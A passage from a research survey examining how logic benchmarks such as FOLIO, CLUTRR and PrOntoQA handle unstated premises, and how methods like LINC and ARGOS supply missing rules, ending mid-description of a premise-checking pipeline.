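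Olausson and colleagues dropped 22 of the 204 problems in FOLIO's validation set because they contained errors. On the remaining 182, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prover helped weaker models more, raising GPT-3.5 from 54.9% to 62.6%. GPT-4 with LINC reached 98.3% on ProofWriter, a synthetic benchmark that states its rules. ProofWriter's sentences are also shorter and easier to translate, so its higher score doesn't establish that unstated facts held the prover back on FOLIO.

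Although the two methods were about equally accurate with GPT-4, they made different mistakes. LINC often lost information that the proof needed. In the main example, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. The translation was:

∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y) → Gains(x, knowledge))
Reads(harry, walden)
Query: Gains(harry, knowledge)

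Prover9 returned "unknown". Olausson and colleagues blame the unstated fact that Harry is a person. This diagnosis is fair but incomplete, because adding Person(harry) would still not give a proof. The formulas as printed also lack Book(walden), a fact lost in translation, since the English sentence does call *Walden* a book.

Other translations lost stated facts because of the predicates they used. A prover given only NaziGermanPolitician(schmidt) cannot derive that Heinrich Schmidt was German. In addition, 13% of GPT-4's translations contained syntax errors.

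The chain-of-thought errors look like failures of deduction. GPT-4 wrote that it had no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then answered "false" when its own reasoning supported "unknown". In another problem, international students with an F-1 visa must apply for one of two kinds of permission, CPT or OPT, to work. GPT-4 concluded that Mike, an international student, has an F-1 visa because he must apply for CPT. This is the fallacy of the converse, since the premises allow that students with other visas may also need CPT. Chain of thought also tended to fail when the required proof was long or complicated.

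But a well-informed reader would also give the first two answers, because mammals are not reptiles and, under American immigration rules, CPT is open only to students with F-1 visas. GPT-4's written steps do not mention either fact, so the criticism of its logic may well be right. In both problems, though, a fact from outside the text changes the answer from "unknown" to a definite one.

The totals are consistent with a prover that rarely proves something the text does not support but misses many conclusions when facts are absent. LINC answered "unknown" on 57% of the problems and chain of thought on 41%, while the reported scores imply that about 36% had that label. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it correctly answered only 60% of the problems labeled "true" or "false", compared with 75% for chain of thought.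 Olausson and colleagues did not count how many of the absent facts were unstated and how many the translation had dropped, so their analysis cannot show what share of the misses was due to unstated rules.

At least one method was wrong on 74 problems, and both were wrong on 21. Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those 21 to be ambiguous or badly specified, even though they had already removed 22 faulty problems. When two such different methods fail on the same problem, a flaw in the problem is a likely cause.

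### Better translators and faulty formulas

Newer results suggest that the early scores understated how well models translate. Schoelkopf and colleagues counted a translation as successful if its formulas led a prover to the marked label, and GPT-4 succeeded on between half and two thirds of conclusions. On this measure, one bad formula can make the translation of a whole story fail.

Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, tested one sentence at a time. They gave the model a list of allowed predicates and names with their meanings, which made the mismatched names that spoiled many EntailmentBank proofs unlikely. Z3, another logic solver, then checked whether the model's formula was equivalent to the official one. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, matched the official formula for 80% of 1,565 FOLIO premises. It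 matched 94% of 159 logic-course exercises, even though their formulas were more complex on average. Much stronger models have since appeared, so current ones can do at least this well.

The harder formulas gave the better score, which seemed odd, so Brunello and colleagues examined 302 FOLIO sentences that both o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini had got wrong in every run. In 93 of them, the official formula was wrong. For example, the formula for "Each building is tall" meant that no building is tall.

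In other cases the official formula was merely incomplete. One premise states that William Dickinson went to Westminster for high school and then to the University of Edinburgh:

Official: Attended(dickinson, westminster) ∧ HighSchool(westminster) ∧ Attended(dickinson, edinburgh)
o3-mini: Attended(dickinson, westminster) ∧ HighSchool(westminster) ∧ Attended(dickinson, edinburgh) ∧ University(edinburgh)

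The test marked o3-mini wrong because the formulas are not equivalent. If "edinburgh" stood for a music festival, the official formula could be true while o3-mini's was false. The list of allowed symbols included the predicate University, and the official formula states that Westminster is a high school, so leaving out that Edinburgh is a university looks like an oversight.

It is debatable whether o3-mini added an unstated fact here or translated a stated one, since the word "University" is part of the name. But if a conclusion were that Dickinson attended a university, o3-mini's formula would prove it, but the official one would not. Brunello and colleagues point out that a fact missing from one formula may appear in another formula of the same story, so omissions like this often don't change the labels.

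Some of the same researchers then checked FOLIO's validation set by hand. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) found errors in the formulas of 42.5% of its 275 entries. This figure overstates how common the errors are, because 73 of the entries are whole stories of about six sentences, and one sentence with a faulty formula makes the whole entry wrong. They estimate that about 18% of individual sentences had faulty formulas. When they scored three models against corrected formulas, accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, though part of the gain may come from the tidier vocabulary that the models also received.

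They also ran Z3 on the original formulas and compared its answers with the labels of the 202 conclusions. The two disagreed on 18% of the conclusions (about 36), mostly because of errors in the formulas. For about 2% of the conclusions (about four), the label depended on background knowledge that the text did not state, and it was unclear whether a reader was allowed to assume it. The corrected dataset gives the missing fact for each of these conclusions in a separate field. This is sensible because it leaves the problem as people wrote it but records the fact that the label depends on.

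### Checking the human proofs

The proof supplied with a story can leave out facts that the conclusion needs, even when the story states them. For *P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024), six annotators wrote English proofs for FOLIO's conclusions. For each step, an annotator wrote a new claim, the numbers of the premises or earlier steps it came from, and the rule of inference. The instructions allowed only one or two premises per step. Annotators checked each other's work in pairs but missed some errors. For example, the sample proof printed in *P-FOLIO* cites a step, D10, that does not exist.

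*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, October 2026) tested whether each claim in these P-FOLIO proofs follows from the premises its writer cited. o3-mini translated the claims into logic, using only the predicates and names in the story's official formulas. It was told to copy mistakes faithfully and to return nothing if that vocabulary could not express a claim. Z3 then checked whether the cited premises and the negation of the claim could all be true at once. If they could not, the premises entailed the claim. The cited premises also had to be consistent with one another.

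Of the 1,514 steps, 143 had no usable translation, and another 66 had structural faults, such as citing a step that did not exist. Z3 checked the remaining 1,305 and found that 1,075 followed from their cited premises and 230 did not. When Ansari and Liza retested those 230 with all of the story's original premises, 191 (83.0%) followed and 39 (17.0%) still did not.

Heinrich Schmidt also appears among the 191. One premise of his story is that he was a German politician, and the other is that he belonged to the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. Both are needed to derive the claim that some German politician belonged to both bodies, but the annotator cited only the second. The limit of two premises per step may have encouraged short citations elsewhere, but it cannot explain this one, since it allows both premises. The annotator presumably had the first premise in mind and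 did not bother to write its number.

Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 claims by hand. With their results, the 230 failures divide as follows:

| Cause of failure | Claims | Share of the 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed premises were in the story but not cited | 191 | 83.0% |
| Error in the annotator's reasoning | 21 | 9.1% |
| Error in o3-mini's translation of the claim | 11 | 4.8% |
| Error in FOLIO's official formula | 7 | 3.0% |

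In a typical translation error, the official formula used "Wildfeed", the name of a program, as a predicate, while o3-mini treated it as a name, so the two formulas were incompatible. In one of the seven annotation errors, the English premise calls Bob a businessman but the official formula makes him only a "business person".

One human annotator made a reasoning error about the Harry Styles song "As It Was". According to the premise, the song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that neither part is true, but "not both" does not imply "neither", and Z3 could not derive that the song is not from the 12th century. The annotator named De Morgan's law as the rule used, which suggests a slip in logic. The slip may have been hard to notice because everyone knows that Harry Styles did not release a song in the 12th century. Adding that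 unstated fact as a premise would have repaired the step.

### How much of the failure is a missing rule?

Missing rules explain very few of the failed claims in the human proofs. Incomplete citation accounts for 83% of those claims, and errors in translation or official formulas for another 8%. The remaining 9% are reasoning errors, and missing rules could account for all of them only if each were a case like the Harry Styles song, where an obvious fact fills the gap.

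This figure is low partly because of how Ansari and Liza chose their problems. They started with 868 problems marked "true" or "false" and kept only the 386 whose official formulas yielded the marked answer without repair. A problem that needs an unstated fact would usually fail that test, so Ansari and Liza excluded most such problems before they examined any proofs.

The excluded problems could contain many more missing rules. In 354 of them, the formulas were readable but did not yield the label. Ansari and Liza found a recognizable fault in 208 of these, and the other 146 remain unexplained. In 75 of the 208, the conclusion used a predicate that appeared in none of the premises, which could be due to a naming error or to a missing rule, as in the thin Tom problem.

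The hand check of the validation set is better evidence on this point, because Brunello and colleagues corrected the formulas and could see what was still missing. They traced about two of the 18 percentage points of disagreement to background knowledge and most of the rest to faulty formulas. The estimate rests on about four conclusions, and it would miss any condition left out of the formulas unnoticed, as may have happened in the James story. Even so, it is far below the rate in the WorldTree explanations, where a missing premise was the most common reason people judged an explanation invalid. FOLIO's reviewers deliberately added such premises, which seems to have reduced the number missing.

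Neither check covers gaps like the one in the moth story. Ansari and Liza left out the problems marked "unknown". Brunello and colleagues included them, but Z3 returns "unknown" when no proof exists, which matches the label even if the missing fact is well known. To find these problems, someone would have to check each conclusion marked "unknown" to see whether a true fact from outside the story settles it.

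## CLUTRR and PrOntoQA: what happens when rules are removed on purpose

FOLIO's "true" and "false" problems contain too few gaps to measure how well a program fills them. Researchers can instead remove some of the known rules from a problem and check whether a program finds them. In *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, Joseph Cotnareanu and three colleagues did this with FOLIO and two other benchmarks, CLUTRR and PrOntoQA, to test ARGOS, their system that gets missing rules from a language model.

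A logic solver could only guess at the altered problems. Language models did better, and ARGOS did better still, although its rules came from the same models. Its gain is large on CLUTRR and less certain on FOLIO. On CLUTRR, the models seem to have known most of the missing rules and to have had more trouble combining them.

### Family stories without kinship rules

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) uses generated short stories about invented families. Each story states some relationships, and the task is to infer one that it leaves out. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. The correct answer to how Brett and Jim are related is that Brett is Jim's grandfather.

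A program builds each CLUTRR problem backwards from its answer. It creates a random family tree, picks a relationship as the answer, and uses a kinship rule to replace it with two relationships that imply it. It then replaces one of those two in the same way, and so on. For example, "Brett is Jim's grandfather" becomes "Brett is Boyd's father" and "Boyd is Jim's father". The first of these then becomes "Brett is Frank's father" and "Frank is Boyd's brother". Crowd workers wrote short passages from such facts, and the program joined the passages into longer stories. The rules never appear in the text, because Sinha and colleagues wanted the systems being tested to learn them from training examples. There are 62 rules, according to *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026).

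Trained annotators with unlimited time solved every problem they tried. Crowd workers with limited time got more than 70% right on stories with up to three facts, but only 40 to 50% on longer ones. The crowd workers presumably all understood family relationships such as grandfather, so they must have lost track of the story.

A typical missing rule has two conditions. Suppose a story says that Anna is Beth's mother and that Beth is Clara's sister:

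Mother(anna, beth)
Sister(beth, clara)
Query: Mother(anna, clara)

A solver returns "unknown". It needs this rule:

∀x ∀y ∀z (Mother(x, y) ∧ Sister(y, z) → Mother(x, z))

In words, a girl's mother is also her sister's mother. Substituting Anna, Beth and Clara for x, y and z gives the conclusion.

But the rule fails for half-sisters who share only a father, so in real life it is a default rule. In CLUTRR it has no exceptions, because every family tree has to satisfy the kinship rules. Sinha and colleagues say in a footnote that they oversimplified kinship to keep the task manageable. A reader who answers "unknown" because Beth and Clara might be half-sisters is reasoning correctly about real families, but that answer is wrong in CLUTRR.

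### Invented categories with every rule stated

PrOntoQA has the opposite design, with every rule stated in the problem. Saparov and He (2022) built it this way in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* to test whether models reason from what they read or recall the answer. In one problem, each cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, and Fae is a cat. The problem also includes several facts about mammals and animals that the proof does not need. The question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. The proof takes two steps, from cat to carnivore and from carnivore to not herbivorous.

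Anyone who knows about cats can answer this without reading the rules. The standard version of PrOntoQA therefore replaces the real categories with invented ones such as "wumpus", so prior knowledge can't supply the answer. Another version keeps the real names but scrambles the rules, so a problem may state that all mammals are cats.

Saparov and He tested InstructGPT, a now-obsolete OpenAI model from 2022, and it did much better when the categories were real and the rules true. Its accuracy on those problems did not fall when the proofs grew from three steps to five, apparently because it skipped steps using knowledge from its training. This result shows how real categories can hide weak reasoning. Most of the model's failed proofs first went wrong at a valid step that led away from the goal, such as concluding that Fae is a mammal. Saparov and He called this a weakness in *proof planning*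 rather than in applying single rules.

### Three ways to make a gap

CLUTRR needed little alteration, since its stories already omit the rules. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) uses a language model to translate a story into facts for a solver, but the solver still needs kinship rules to combine them. Most such systems have relied on a person to write these rules, which Cotnareanu and colleagues did not allow. They also turned the task into 1,000 true-or-false questions, half about the correct relationship and half about a wrong one chosen at random.

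Some of the stated rules were deleted from PrOntoQA problems. Nobody could guess a missing rule about an invented category such as wumpuses, so the test used the version with real categories and true rules, which gave 59 problems. However, a model can also recall the answers in this version. If "each cat is a carnivore" is deleted, a model may restore the rule, or it may just recall that cats eat meat.

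Deleting rules from FOLIO would not have worked, because many of them are not common knowledge and nobody could restore them. Human annotators instead reworded part of each problem so that two phrases no longer matched. After discarding the failures, they had 108 problems. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, a follow-up by an overlapping group, gives an example in which "teacher" replaces "professor" in some sentences. The proof then needs a rule to connect them:

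∀x (Professor(x) ↔ Teacher(x))

The sign ↔ means "if and only if", which makes this rule poor common sense, since most teachers are not professors. Another replacement turns "NBA player" into "pro basketball player". Cotnareanu and colleagues say the proof then needs the rule that professional basketball players are in the NBA, which is false for those who play in Spain. A reader who guesses that someone has swapped the words will supply the rule anyway. A more careful reader might prefer to answer "unknown", but the altered problems do not offer that option.

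### How ARGOS finds a rule

ARGOS receives each problem both as text and as logic. Frank's story looks like this:

Father(brett, frank)
Brother(frank, boyd)
Father(boyd, jim)
Query: Grandfather(brett, jim)

The system then repeats these steps:

1. A solver tries to prove the query and its negation. If it can prove neither, it returns the *backbone*, which is every simple fact, or negation of one, that already follows. Here the backbone starts as the three stated facts.
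2. The language model answers the question five times by chain of thought. If the answers agree strongly enough, ARGOS accepts the majority answer and stops. The agreement it requires starts at 100% and falls by ten points each round.
3. ARGOS picks two facts from the backbone, starting with those that share a person or thing with the most others. The fact about Frank and Boyd comes first, since it shares a person with each of the other two. ARGOS might pair it with the fact that Brett is Frank's father.
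4. The language model fills in a blank: if Brett is Frank's father and Frank is Boyd's brother, then Brett is Boyd's what? The right answer is "father".
5. The same model scores the new rule for common sense, without seeing the story, and then for relevance to the story. Each score is the probability of a favorable answer to a yes-or-no question, and both must exceed 0.3.
6. ARGOS adds the first rule that passes and returns to step 1. If no rule passes, it falls back on the majority answer from step 2.

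After the first addition, the solver can derive that Brett is Boyd's father, and this fact is added to the backbone. In a later round, ARGOS can pair it with the fact that Boyd is Jim's father. The model supplies "grandfather" as Brett's relation to Jim, and the solver completes the proof. If the question were whether Brett is Jim's uncle, the solver would also need a rule that a grandfather is not an uncle.

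The rules that ARGOS adds are about particular people, unlike the general rule about mothers and sisters. Both conditions of an added rule are already in the backbone, so adding "if these two facts hold, Brett is Boyd's father" has the same effect as adding "Brett is Boyd's father". The last rule in the example in effect asserts the query. Govier objected to premises of this kind because they can make any argument valid. ARGOS guards against them only by scoring the rules, and its threshold of 0.3 can admit a rule that the model considers more likely false than true. People reviewed 50 rules that Llama 3 8B had proposed for FOLIO and found that the common-sense score was right about 76% of them and the relevance score about 91%.

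### Narrower searches

Two earlier methods also add statements to a problem, but they choose from a much smaller range. LLM-Tres, which Toroghi and colleagues published in 2024, tries every rule that links one proposition in the problem to another. A language model gives each rule a probability, and LLM-Tres multiplies the probabilities along each proof and accepts the most probable one. It cannot produce the rule about mothers and sisters, because that rule has two conditions. It also cannot introduce a concept that the problem doesn't mention. In one of Cotnareanu and colleagues' examples, an arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, and the question is whether white absorbs the sun. ARGOS could add that a white coat reflects sunlight, but LLM-Tres could not, because the text never mentions reflection.

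The other method can add only what the text already implies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-of-Thought*, had a language model extract "if... then" statements from a text. A program then expanded them with three laws:

- *Double negation*: "not not p" is the same as p.
- *Contraposition*: "if p then q" is the same as "if not q then not p".
- *Transitivity*: "if p then q" and "if q then r" give "if p then r".

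Suppose a text says that people without keyboard skills cannot use a computer, and that people who cannot use a computer cannot write essays in a word processor. The program derives that anyone who can write essays in a word processor has keyboard skills, and adds this sentence to the prompt.

Liu and colleagues offered this as a remedy for losses in translation, such as the missing facts in the *Walden* problem. The model still reads the original text, so it avoids those losses, but the three laws cannot supply the fact that Harry is a person. In their test on 135 FOLIO problems, GPT-4 scored 83.0% when it answered directly and 83.6% with the added sentences, while LINC scored 55.6%. The advantage over LINC seems to come far more from keeping the original text than from adding sentences to it.

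### What the altered problems showed

Cotnareanu and colleagues compared these methods using Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Each cell gives the three accuracies in that order.

| Method | CLUTRR | FOLIO | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 50 / 50 / 50% | 43 / 43 / 43% | 50 / 50 / 50% |
| LLM-Tres | 51 / 51 / 53% | 66 / 63 / 63% | 80 / 83 / 76% |
| Chain of thought | 59 / 68 / 66% | 66 / 68 / 72% | 82 / 90 / 93% |
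| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 59 / 69 / 69% | 66 / 71 / 77% | 97 / 95 / 93% |
| Logic-of-Thought, 20 samples | 71 / 70 / 69% | 57 / 69 / 70% | 88 / 97 / 95% |
| ARGOS | 78 / 76 / 78% | 70 / 81 / 80% | 98 / 97 / 97% |

The solver does no better than guessing, which confirms that rules it needs are missing. Its score on each benchmark is the same for all three language models because it was given the same formulas each time. PrOntoQA is a weak test of filling in missing rules, since voting alone already scores at least 93%.

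On CLUTRR, ARGOS beat self-consistency by 7 to 19 points, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain with 1,000 problems. ARGOS also used slightly fewer chains of thought, averaging 18.4 per problem compared with 20. With Llama 3 70B, it changed 112 of self-consistency's answers from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong, so 76% of these changes were corrections. If it had changed answers at random, about 31% would have been corrections, because self-consistency was wrong on 31% of the problems.

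The FOLIO results are weaker evidence. With Llama 3 70B, the lead over self-consistency is three points, or about three of the 108 problems. Cotnareanu and colleagues report confidence intervals of roughly one point either way, but treating the problems as separate trials would give a margin of more than seven points.

They also tested ARGOS with parts removed, using Llama 3 8B. Without the majority vote, so that only the solver could settle a question, accuracy on CLUTRR fell slightly, from 76% to 72%. On FOLIO it fell from 81% to 59%, which is below self-consistency's 71%. So the solver did most of the work on CLUTRR, while on FOLIO the added rules helped mainly by giving the language model more to read before it voted. The other parts made little difference on FOLIO:

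| Version of ARGOS | FOLIO, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81% |
| No relevance score | 80% |
| No common-sense score | 79% |
| Neither score | 79% |
| No backbone to guide the choice of facts | 79% |
| Neither scores nor backbone | 76% |

Each percentage point represents about one problem, so most of these differences could be noise. But even the last version, which adds whatever the model first proposes about a random pair, scores above self-consistency.

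### Missing knowledge or poor planning?

Cotnareanu and colleagues could check on CLUTRR whether ARGOS had found what was missing, because they knew the rules behind the stories. They gave the solver all the kinship rules and noted which facts its proof used. In 65% of the problems, ARGOS with Llama 3 8B had added at least one new fact that the proof needed. A long proof needs several such facts, so the share of problems in which it found them all must be lower. Its 72% score without voting suggests that this share was roughly 44%, if the system guessed whenever the solver found no proof and half of those guesses were right.

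They also report that the added rules never changed the answer that the full set of kinship rules gave. If this also held for Llama 3 70B, the 35 wrong changes must have come from the vote. A likely explanation, from the follow-up paper, is that true but useless additions sometimes mislead the model.

All the added rules came from the same models that had given wrong answers. A model that can fill in "father" for Brett and Boyd has the knowledge it needs, so missing knowledge can't explain its earlier error. In one CLUTRR problem, chain of thought listed several unconnected facts and then wrongly concluded that Shantel was Laura's aunt. After three rounds, ARGOS had added enough intermediate relationships to halve the remaining proof, and it reached the right answer. The chain-of-thought error looks like the planning problem that Saparov and He had found in an older model.

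Other results fit this explanation. Llama 3 70B presumably contains at least as much kinship knowledge as Llama 3 8B, yet both scored 69% with self-consistency. Logic-of-Thought, which adds no new information, raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 59% to 71%, although it barely changed the Llama models' accuracy. Putting the kinship rules in the prompt and running self-consistency again would test the explanation directly. If accuracy hardly rose, missing rules could not have been the main problem.

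Some errors on CLUTRR may also be reading errors. Sinha and colleagues found in 2019 that networks reading the stories did much worse than one given the relationships directly. Mohsenvand found the same with a recent system. When it was given the relationships, it learned exactly the 62 rules and solved every story with five to ten of them. When a 7-billion-parameter language model had to extract the relationships from the text, accuracy on the test stories was only 65%.

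### Does it matter which rules are added?

ARGOS stops at the first proof it finds, and another set of added rules might have led to another proof. Cotnareanu and colleagues argue that the answer would still be the same. Let P be the premises, Q the query and C the whole of common sense, and suppose that P and C do not contradict each other. Let C₁ and C₂ be two sets of rules from C. The proof takes two lines:

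If P with C₁ entails Q, and P with C₂ entails ¬Q, then P with both entails Q and ¬Q, because adding premises never invalidates a proof. C₁ and C₂ are both part of C, so P and C would contradict each other, which we assumed they do not.

The proof is correct, but default rules break its assumption. Suppose a story mentions half-sisters without using the word:

Mother(anna, beth)
Sister(beth, clara)
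Mother(diane, clara)
Query: Mother(anna, clara)

If ARGOS adds a rule that sisters have the same mother, the solver proves that Anna is Clara's mother. It could equally add a rule that nobody has two mothers:

∀x ∀y ∀z (Mother(x, z) ∧ Mother(y, z) → x = y)

Given that Anna and Diane are different people, the solver now proves that Anna is *not* Clara's mother. Most people would accept either rule on its own, and ARGOS scores each rule without the story, so the answer depends on which rule it adds first. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) also found that models can introduce errors when they write overly general rules for everyday inferences.

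Cotnareanu and colleagues list some real failures of this kind. In one FOLIO problem, Fido is either a Bengal tiger or a cat, but the language model, prompted without context, outputs that Fido is a dog. In another, Detroit City is a horse. Even CLUTRR does not fully satisfy the assumption, since Mohsenvand found nine short stories in which the benchmark's own rules give two different relationships for the same pair.

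*Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* assumes that each person's commonsense beliefs are consistent, but not that everyone shares the same ones. It defines the right answer as the one most people would reach. Its method, PACS, samples several lines of reasoning, favors steps that leave fewer possibilities open, and takes a majority vote. In the half-sister story, nearly everyone who noticed that Diane was Clara's mother would abandon the rule about sisters, so a vote among these readers would give the right answer without anyone having to list the exceptions. PACS can do the same only if the language model's samples resemble what those readers would think.

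### Newer models and harder tests

Cotnareanu and colleagues tested ARGOS only with Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, partly because it needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which closed models did not provide. They also removed problems that had failed to translate properly into logic. When they put these back, accuracy with Llama 3 8B fell from 80% to 78% on FOLIO. On QUAIL, a set of reading-comprehension questions drawn largely from web pages, it fell from 82% to 73%, still above self-consistency's 68%. Faulty translation therefore seems to lower accuracy more on loosely written text.

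The follow-up paper also tests GPT-OSS-120B, a newer model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that reasons at length before answering. On the altered FOLIO, it scored 82% with self-consistency. Llama 3.3 70B scored 77% with self-consistency, 80% with ARGOS and 88% with PACS. The older model with a good search method therefore scored higher than the newer one with voting alone, though the test is small and rather artificial. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test, given FOLIO's faulty problems and connecting rules like the one about teachers and professors.

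Newer CLUTRR scores are available for the original task, in which a system chooses among about twenty relationships. Mohsenvand collected published results of 56.3% for Llama 3 70B, 57.6 to 61.9% for GPT-4o, and 73.2% for the best frontier reasoning model. These are not comparable with ARGOS's scores, because guessing on the original task gives only about 5%. Still, even the best frontier reasoning model had trouble with these stories, which trained people solve perfectly given enough time.

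The altered problems can't show whether a model can tell when something is missing, because every answer is "true" or "false". *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested this on statements from SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology, by removing one to four of the premises needed for a conclusion and asking models whether the rest were enough. The models reached an F1 score of about 0.93, where 1 means catching every incomplete case with no false alarms. This suggests that models can avoid filling a gap when they are asked to look for one. Avoiding this may be harder in a story about sisters, where a reader can supply the missing rule without noticing.

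## Everyday inferences and arguments: asking models to write the missing premise

The missing rule in a CLUTRR story is always about kinship, but in a political argument or a description of a scene, the missing premise could be almost any sentence. Researchers have asked language models to write such premises for arguments, pairs of short descriptions and explanations. The models usually write a sensible premise that helps reach the conclusion, but it is harder to show that the premise is true and does more than repeat the conclusion.

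### Choosing between two warrants

The *Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, which Ivan Habernal and colleagues published in 2018, is an early test that asks models to choose a missing premise rather than write one. It gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate *warrants*. A warrant is an unstated premise that connects a reason to a claim. One candidate connects the reason to the given claim, while the other, combined with the same reason, supports the opposite claim.

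Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give an example from the test set. The claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it. These are the warrants:

A: Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
B: All other search engines redirect to Google.

The answer is A. If B were true, people who tried to avoid Google would end up there anyway. Even with A, the argument is not a formal proof, because a reader also has to know that Google is a search engine and that having alternatives makes a monopoly less harmful.

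In a 2018 competition where guessing would score 50%, all but one of the systems scored 60% or less. BERT, a language model that Google released later that year, reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, with a median of 71%. Untrained people scored 80%, and trained people scored 91%. BERT's score was suspiciously high, because the 1,210 training examples could hardly have taught it enough about monopolies and the arguments' other subjects.

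BERT had learned a shortcut in the wording. When only one warrant contained the word "not", that warrant was correct 61% of the time, and this rule applied to 64% of the items. Other common words such as "is" and "do" also helped predict the correct warrant. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, it still reached 71% in its best run.

They then added a second version of each item with the opposite claim. In the second version of the Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the reason stays the same, and the correct answer becomes B. A system that always picks the answer containing "not" now gets only one of the two versions right. On this balanced test, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

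The twins also block a second shortcut. Other search engines really don't redirect to Google, so a model could solve the original item by choosing the more believable warrant, but in the twin the correct warrant is false. BERT is very small by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about newer models. A high score on the original items alone would also be weak evidence.

### Writing a premise for an argument

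In *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models*, Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan (2021) asked a model to write the missing premise. The largest set of arguments with known missing premises had only about 1,700 items, so they trained BART, another small language model, on about 50,000 items from a collection of short stories called ART. Each item gives the beginning and end of a story, and the model must write an event that explains the ending. In the best version, BART also received another model's guess about what the person in the first sentence intended.

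Crowd workers judged the results for 50 arguments from each of three datasets. They found 56% to 66% of the best system's premises plausible, compared with 38% to 50% without the guesses about intentions.

"Plausible" was a single yes-or-no judgment that covered grammar, relevance, common sense and whether the premise completed the argument. A sensible premise can still leave a gap in the argument. In one example, the claim was that vaccinations should be mandatory for all children because they save lives, and the system added that vaccinations are the best way to prevent childhood diseases. Someone could accept both the reason and the added premise and still oppose mandatory vaccination, because neither connects what is best for health with what the law should require.

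### Commonsense axioms for pairs of sentences

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), released in 2015, contains many sentence pairs that people labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In one pair, a woman is chatting as she drinks her coffee in one sentence and is silent in the other. The label is contradiction, and the unstated rule is that people who are chatting are not silent. A later version, e-SNLI, adds a human-written explanation to each pair.

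Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025), in *Filling the Gap*, tested whether a model labels such pairs better if it writes the rule down first. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 2,000 pairs from SNLI and 2,000 from Adversarial NLI, a harder dataset whose writers tried to find pairs that models get wrong. One prompt asked for a single sentence of commonsense knowledge, which they call an *axiom*, without revealing the label. Another prompt gave the model the pair and the axiom and asked for the label. For comparison, the model also labeled each pair without an axiom and added a one-sentence explanation. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

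| Marked label | SNLI, no axiom | SNLI, with axiom | Adversarial, no axiom | Adversarial, with axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 95.0% | 98.7% | 72.8% | 83.7% |
| Contradiction | 63.4% | 66.3% | 76.8% | 66.2% |
| Neutral | 52.4% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 39.1% |
| All pairs | 70.6% | 65.0% | 62.9% | 64.2% |

Jayaweera and colleagues conclude that axioms help the model recognize entailment. But with axioms, the model also answered "entailment" more often when that was wrong. Their error counts imply that it gave this answer for 57% of the SNLI pairs, up from 47%, although only 34% have that label. The share of its "entailment" answers that were correct fell from 69% to 60% on SNLI and from 75% to 68% on the adversarial pairs. These changes may not be due to the axioms alone, because only the prompt with the axiom included a worked example.

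In a typical mistake, the first sentence describes a man playing an electric guitar on stage, the second says he is performing for cash, and the correct label is neutral. Llama supplied the axiom that people often perform music in public for money. This is true as a default rule, but the man might be playing for charity. The model answered "neutral" without the axiom and "entailment" with it. The moth story in FOLIO has the same weakness.

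Axioms helped more when the missing premise was a simple fact about places. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man looking out from a press box and the second describes a man sitting in a casino. The model missed the contradiction when it answered directly, but the axiom that nobody can be in two places at once exposes it. Even this axiom depends on the exercise's convention that both sentences describe the same man at the same moment.

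To judge the axioms, Jayaweera and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each one from 1 to 10, and counted 6 or more as correct. They call this measure factuality, but the prompt asked how *helpful* the axiom was, not whether it was true, and it also showed Claude the marked label. On SNLI, 94% of the axioms for entailment pairs passed, but only 25% of those for neutral pairs. Overall, 70% of the axioms passed, compared with 83% of the explanations that Llama wrote after choosing a label. Jayaweera and colleagues suspect the explanations did better because they mostly paraphrased the two sentences, which would mean that Claude was rewarding restatement.

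The January 2026 revision adds a hybrid method that uses axioms selectively, based on the judge's ratings, and improves accuracy by 1.99 to 6.88 points. The judge is given the correct label, so it can reject an axiom for supporting the wrong one. New pairs come without labels, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a working system would achieve.

### Checking the premises with a SAT solver

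In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Xuyao Feng and Anthony Hunter use a solver to decide whether the added premises complete the argument. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. DeepSeek V3.2, a language model, reads the stated premise and the claim and writes one, two or three intermediate premises.
2. A parser converts every sentence into an *abstract meaning representation*, a graph that records who does what to whom. The graph omits articles, tense and the difference between singular and plural.
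3. A program rewrites each graph as short statements joined by "and" and "not". "A tiger is walking in the cage" becomes agent(walk, tiger) ∧ location(walk, cage).
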